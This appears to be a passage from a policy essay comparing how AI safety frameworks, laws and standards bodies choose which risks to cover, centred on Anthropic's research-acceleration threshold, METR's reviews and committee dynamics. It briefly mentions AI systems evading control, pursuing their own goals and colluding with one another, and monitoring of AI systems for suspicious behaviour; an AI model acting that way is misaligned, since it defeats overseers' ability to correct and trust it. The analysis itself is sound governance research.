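The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding and comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that matched the highest scorer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

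The ranking is less reliable than the individual findings. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third. They also scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, considered more evidence about companies' behaviour and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. A company may not keep its written promises. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

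In the study, no company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover types of risk that it had not already listed, so a framework is likely to keep the categories it started with. The study's own list of expected risks is similarly limited to weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI-accelerated research, so a company loses no marks there for ignoring discrimination or job losses.

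### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic came first in the study, which scored the May 2025 version of its policy. That version committed Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it was sure the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An employee defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones.

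The new policy kept a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April after readers found it unclear. Under the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The company can also reach the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in its overall pace of progress, so that it makes two years' progress at the old rate in one year. For this second route, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must look likely to produce even faster progress.

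In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computers to run experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' work, so they have to do four to nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to around ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, although such polls are weak evidence.

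Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, however, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which had access to both versions, calculated that one set of figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public report understated the acceleration. The public wording was accurate for that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

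In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

By October METR's estimate was higher. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A threshold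 of two falls in the middle of that range, so the benchmarks could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors. On 2 November it wrote in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had done so. These statements are compatible because the policy counts expectations about future models. That rule is sensible for a risk that shows up in benchmarks only after the research has happened, but it makes the decision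 hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or say how much faster it expected to progress. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers accelerate.

Anthropic also decides what happens once it has met the threshold. It plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and further risk reports. It has stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

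The outside reviews still give the public much more than the company's word. METR (2026) agreed with the February report's conclusion on other grounds but found its evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". The newsletter writer Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but came to think, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming.

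### California's SB 53 and other laws

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must describe how they use national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so guidance from a body like the Frontier Model Forum can influence what companies do under the law. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

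The law also limits which risks a framework has to address. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These categories are close to the ones companies had already chosen. Discrimination that deprived thousands of people of jobs would not qualify, even if well documented. Faster AI research is not on the list either, although it could lead to harms that are.

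A company that faces fines for breaking specific promises has a reason to make vaguer ones. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues scored the policy because it was more comprehensive. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, the policy's more detailed promises remain voluntary.

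New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The EU code is stricter about content because signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets criteria the companies did not set.

### Special knowledge and low cost

The companies may have chosen these risks because they know things outsiders do not. They can study a model months before its release, and some models never reach the public. Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. METR found it useful to learn when most employees had gained access to an unreleased model, which nobody could have worked out from product launches. Without such information, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing how fast research was accelerating.

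Companies' special knowledge explains the monitoring of 2026 better than the choices of 2023, when chatbots could do little research and companies had hardly any inside evidence of loss of control. Many of their founders, like many academics, already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that belief probably influenced the first frameworks more than anything the companies had measured. Special knowledge doesn't explain the omissions either. Anthropic regularly publishes data on how people use its models at work, and few outsiders can know more about the subject, but it has set no threshold for job losses.

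Commercial cost better explains which risks the frameworks omit. A promise about a future model costs developers little until the model exists, and refusing to help make nerve gas loses them few customers. A limit on job losses would restrict the automation they sell. A limit on discrimination would affect products already on the market, and a threshold for concentration of power might apply to the developers themselves.

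Some companies have also weakened their promises as their models approached capability thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the one for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. The timing suggests a motive but does not prove one. The version of Anthropic's policy that the study scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without them.

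In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and filters to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, before establishing that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Such filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

AI-accelerated research is the hardest risk for the cost explanation to account for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that AI that builds better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company looking only for risks that cost little to address would probably not have chosen this one. But Anthropic would want to measure the speed of its research anyway, and since February it has not promised to slow down when the threshold is met.

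## Comparing the cases: why risks are left out and what practitioners add

The table compares the nine cases on who took part, which risks the drafters left out or weakened, what compliance amounts to, and what practitioners knew that others did not.

| Case | Who took part | Risks left out or weakened | What compliance means | What practitioners knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Anyone at the IETF; fee-paying members at ETSI | Later theft of keys, in ETSI's variant only | A product that works with others | Which network equipment would drop the new protocol's traffic |
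| Power-grid security | Mostly utilities, with a federal regulator approving the text | Attacks on many small sites at once | Audits and possible fines | When a patch is riskier than the flaw it repairs |
| Online tracking | Advertisers, browser makers and campaigners for Do Not Track; industry alone for the consent framework | Profiling by large platforms on their own sites; copying of data by bidders | A signal that companies could ignore, or a record of consent | What records advertisers and auditors need |
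| NIST framework | NIST staff, after comments from more than 240 organisations | Misinformation and climate change, on White House orders not yet carried out | The company's own records | How laboratory results differ from ordinary use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National delegations, with no good public count of company staff | No harm by name, but no limit on any harm either | An auditor's certificate | How quickly detailed tests go out of date |
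| Standards for the AI Act | About half from companies and consultancies, depending on the count | Environmental damage; a catalogue of risks, postponed | A presumption of conformity | How to write testable requirements, though few could |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen independent experts, with separate workshops for developers | Discrimination, which became optional | A signature, with reports to the AI Office | Why nobody can monitor a model that others have downloaded |
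| AILuminate | Mostly researchers and engineers, with company funding | Bias, long conversations and the actions of agents | A grade | How developers can cheat on a test by accident |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Each developer for itself | Discrimination, job losses and concentration of power | Mostly the developer's own judgement | What unreleased models can do |

The reasons for these omissions vary. Most developers left job losses out of their own safety policies, the White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, and MLCommons chose a test format that could not handle long conversations.

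### Where commercial interest fits

The best direct evidence of commercial interest comes from online tracking, where the advertisers' lawyer said the industry could no longer treat the signal as an opt-out because so many people were sending it. Commercial interest also explains the frontier safety frameworks fairly well, since most of the promises in them required little of developers at first.

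Companies rarely agreed with one another. Browser makers opposed advertising networks on tracking, FirstEnergy opposed other utilities on outside review, and Hugging Face opposed the EU code's list of mandatory risks, most of which the largest developers already covered. Large browser makers supported the stricter Do Not Track text. When the EU code's drafters made discrimination an optional risk, campaigners and members of parliament objected, but apparently no large company did. A risk may therefore be more likely to stay in a standard if some powerful firms want it there than if firms have no say.

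Many such firms support work on security. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in which Cohere, which omits autonomous models from its safety framework, names four outside groups whose guidance and standards it contributes to. Three work on security, and the fourth is MLCommons. This is only one company, but the pattern makes sense, because a company can sell its customers security but not limits on its own power. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. The frontier frameworks mostly support this claim. The EU code does include concentration of power among the things companies should consider, but companies did not draft it.

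### Where measurement fits

Discrimination in hiring is a good test of the measurement explanation because it comes up in many of the cases. A company with the data can count how many older and younger applicants its tool rejects, whichever standard it follows. Yet NIST lists fairness among the qualities to evaluate and JTC 21 is drafting a standard on bias, while the EU code makes addressing discrimination optional, and AILuminate and most frontier frameworks omit it. Ease of measurement cannot explain the difference, because the count is equally easy in each case. Cost and law explain it better, since a company can satisfy NIST's framework at little expense and the AI Act puts duties on makers of hiring tools.

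This comparison is slightly unfair to the standards for general-purpose AI. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi studied standards for bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and interviewed 50 people who write formal standards, use them or work for rival bodies. Roberts and Ziosi explain that researchers have well-tested methods for reducing bias in a system that sorts people into groups, such as "interview" and "reject". But a language model produces text for countless purposes, and its developer often doesn't know what other companies will build on it. The share of older people who get interviews is only one of many things to check. MLCommons and the drafters of the EU code therefore have a better excuse than the maker of a hiring tool would.

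Even when a gap between groups is easy to measure, someone still has to decide how large a gap is too large. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, holds that a gap may indicate discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. The hiring tool in the earlier example accepted 80 per cent of qualified applicants over 50 and 95 per cent of qualified younger ones. Eighty is about 84 per cent of 95, so the tool would pass, although it denied about 60 people a fair chance at a job. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. An international committee could therefore agree on how to measure the gap but not on a limit. In one technical report, ISO and IEC avoid the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy, without dealing directly with fairness.

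Some of what drafters call a measurement problem is therefore a disagreement about values. Real measurement problems explain some omissions, such as AILuminate's lack of a test for emotional dependence that grows over months. But developers track loss of control without a reliable test for it, so a company that cares enough about a risk can include it in its policy even when it can't measure the risk well.

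### What American lawmakers and agencies leave out

If industry committees were the main cause of the gaps, documents written by lawmakers and government agencies should have fewer gaps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this. It covers 24 kinds of risk and 684 US federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered each risk. In the table, "in depth" means a document set out specific measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

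| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
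| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Power centralisation means that a few organisations gain most of the control over AI and most of its benefits. Devaluation of human effort may affect artists, writers and programmers when machines can produce similar work. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or triggering failures in one another. Almost half the documents mention the security of AI systems, while barely 1 per cent mention multi-agent risks.

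Standards committees cannot be the only reason these risks get so little attention, because they did not write these documents. But companies also lobby Congress and federal agencies, so commercial interest could have contributed to both sets of gaps. The study leaves out private standards, so it cannot show whether they cover these risks better or worse. It also leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, such as competition law, which can restrain a dominant company whatever it sells. And it gives a minor bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order.

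The scoring is a smaller worry. According to CSET, the think tank whose archive supplied the documents, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the scoring project, found that the model tended to give too much credit to documents that used the language of governance. If so, the lowest counts are probably too high, and the real gaps would be larger than the scores show.

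Hung and colleagues suggest that the neglected social and economic risks raise questions about values and who gets what that the people affected find hard to agree on. They describe multi-agent risks as new and highly technical, and say little is settled about who is accountable when agents cause harm. Standards seem to have a similar gap, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that existing standards do not yet adequately reflect what is distinctive about agents. The novelty of agents may explain this gap better than lobbying does.

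Government and industry documents differ on two risks. Of the 87 federal documents that mention discrimination, 37 cover it in depth, one of the highest proportions in the study. Federal drafters evidently found practical measures to propose for discrimination, which most frontier developers leave out of their frameworks. By contrast, only 38 of the 684 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, although many developers' frameworks cover loss of control. Companies seem to have given this risk more attention than the federal government has, even though it is very hard to measure.

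The number of documents addressing a risk also doesn't match how serious experts think it is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated how severe the same 24 risks would be over the next five years if nobody took new measures against them. After each round, they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three highest risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophic results, such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

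One of the three risks at 3.49 was competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead. It appears in 251 of the federal documents, while power centralisation appears in 21. Neither is easy to test for, so ease of measurement does not explain the difference well. Politics might explain it, because competition with China was already a government priority. But the scoring model may also have counted documents that only urged the United States to compete.

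Panel members rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and those who study a danger may overrate it. Only 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation, but when the whole panel could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Industry did not dominate the survey, since 4 per cent of those who gave their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies and 13 per cent for other companies. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would reduce each risk, so a standard may not be able to do much about a severe risk that few documents mention.

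### Pairs of similar cases

The IETF refused the banks' request and ETSI granted a similar one, but ETSI only had to approve an optional profile. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that membership rules matter.

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are a closer match, since the signals are nearly the same and only Global Privacy Control has legal backing. But companies also have to do less to comply with it, so the legal backing may not fully explain its greater success.

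In the European cases, the wording of the law probably mattered more than who did the drafting. Independent experts drafted the EU code while a committee, JTC 21, worked on standards, both in support of the AI Act. The experts made addressing discrimination optional, while JTC 21 continued to work on bias, which is the opposite of what we would expect if independence from industry protected inconvenient risks. JTC 21 had less choice, because the Act gives makers of high-risk systems duties that the standards have to support. The code's experts could argue that those same duties made a further duty in the code unnecessary.

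### How commercial participation slows a committee

Companies can also affect a standard by prolonging the argument about it. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) measured this at the IETF between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was becoming commercial. For each working group, Simcoe calculated the share of mailing-list addresses that ended in .com or .net, called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

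Because a busy group might be slow for reasons unrelated to commerce, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF published without endorsing them. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but companies have much less reason to fight over the unendorsed ones. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or almost eight months. Other versions of the calculation gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point.

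Proposals from academic and non-profit authors also took about five months longer than those from companies, again relative to the unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that large companies can trade concessions across several standards, while a university researcher with one proposal has little to offer in return.

Simcoe measured delay, not which risks the standards covered, and some of the delay may have been useful because proposals can improve during debate. But delay can affect coverage when a committee has a deadline. ISO cancels projects that take too long, and JTC 21 postponed its catalogue of risks to save time. If proposals from academics and charities also move more slowly at ISO and JTC 21, committees there may be more likely to drop them. This is speculative, since Simcoe studied engineers arguing about internet protocols rather than committees deciding how to treat social harms.

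A company that cannot win in one committee may also try another. Simcoe describes a theory by the economists Lerner and Tirole in which companies choose the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. Simcoe thought this mattered little at the IETF, which had very few competitors in setting internet standards, but the banks later found one.

Many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw a similar imbalance in AI standards. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months, so a newcomer might reach that point only when the standard is about to be published.

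Some interviewees said that wider participation had slowed the work further, so making committees more representative may conflict with making them faster. When people could not attend regularly, others replaced them and reopened questions the group had almost settled. Some newcomers also misunderstood the procedures.

Some of the most relevant AI developers hardly take part in formal standards work, and interviewees named OpenAI as one of them. A browser and a website need a shared protocol to communicate, but a chatbot works without an international standard on bias, so its developer has less reason to attend. These companies prefer faster bodies, among which Roberts and Ziosi include the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons. Formal committees can therefore be too heavily influenced by some large companies while lacking knowledge that the developers of the newest models have.

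Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety, so the number who held a view does not show how common it is. They also warn that people who write standards have an interest in their own institution writing more of them.

### Practitioner knowledge that improved a standard

The best contributions from practitioners kept a standard's purpose but changed how the standard achieved it. The browser makers' connection tests did this for TLS 1.3, and the utilities' warnings about hasty patches did it for the grid standards.

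*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) gives another example, a standard format for listing the models and datasets in an AI product. Practitioners in the OpenChain working group prompted the drafters to add a field for the standards that a model or dataset already meets, because auditors need this information. The change gave people outside the company more to check.

Other claims of expertise mainly reduced what companies had to do. Examples include the utilities' appeal to "reasonable business judgment" and the advertisers' one-year rule for keeping records, which turned out to have exceptions. Google and Microsoft used confidential papers, which independent experts could not easily answer, to argue for making discrimination optional.

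Useful knowledge is usually specific enough for someone else to check. An engineer can test whether a scanner crashes a particular controller, but nobody can test "reasonable business judgment" that way. It also helps to ask how far an exception should extend, as FERC did when it refused to apply the utilities' exception to new equipment.

Some claims, like the banks', are both true and convenient. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* warns that most organisations do not keep very detailed records, so a standard that demands them becomes impractical. This is probably right, but companies seldom keep records that nobody requires, so they could use the same argument to excuse almost any gap. A committee could instead require these records only for new systems, much as FERC did with equipment.

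### Rules that changed the outcome

Fixed thresholds have the strongest quantitative evidence, because NERC's survey compared two ways of listing critical assets for the same companies and the same grid. Other causes are therefore unlikely to explain much of the increase in coverage, though the survey did not measure safety. A threshold also requires something measurable. Drafters can use voltage for substations, but they have no equally convenient measure of manipulation.

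The evidence that legal backing helps is also fairly strong. The privacy signals are one example. Another is the grid standards, which improved because FERC kept sending the industry back to revise them. Older certification schemes worked better where companies also faced government inspection. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough without enforced rules. That is a reasonable reading of the incentives, but the experts it surveyed rated risks and did not test any rules. Legal backing helps mainly with what the law names, as EN 18286 showed.

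Outside drafters are faster, but they do not reliably cover more risks. The EU code's experts finished in about nine months, while EN 18286 took more than three years, although a harmonised standard has to pass more formal stages. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, offer a theoretical reason for the difference in speed. They treat a consensus committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own proposal. Waiting can help the better proposal win, but sometimes an immediate random choice would be better. They also consider letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock, a role that NIST's staff and the EU's experts could roughly fill. The theory does not predict which risks a neutral drafter would include. Between drafts, NIST's staff made fairness more prominent, while the EU's experts made discrimination less prominent.

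Roberts and Ziosi also warn that ISO and IEC's existing fast-track procedures increase the risk of corporate capture, because a faster process can get less scrutiny. They would rather have formal bodies write general standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed tests of the newest models to more agile groups, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This would use each body's strengths but also give groups like MLCommons more control over what the tests cover.

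Open records make it much easier to find out who asked for a change, but there is weaker evidence that they affect the outcome. Campaigners who read the EU code's published drafts may have won some concessions on fundamental rights, but the experts did not restore discrimination as a risk that developers must assess. Drafts also reveal little about private discussions, such as the developers' workshops.

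Paying public-interest experts to attend may be the most popular proposal, but it has the weakest evidence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends funding, formal liaison roles and diversity mandates to bring in small firms, Indigenous communities and countries outside the rich world. Roberts and Ziosi favour small, continuing grants for academics and people from poorer countries. The groups the EU already funds have gained seats and even the chair of a working group, but the published texts don't show which clauses they changed.

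A funder could test the idea without great expense by paying for an experienced public-interest expert on each of several randomly chosen committees and comparing the resulting standards with those from other committees. Duflo and colleagues used a similar design to study auditors in Gujarat. The grants would need to last at least three years, since a newcomer might spend half that time learning the procedures.
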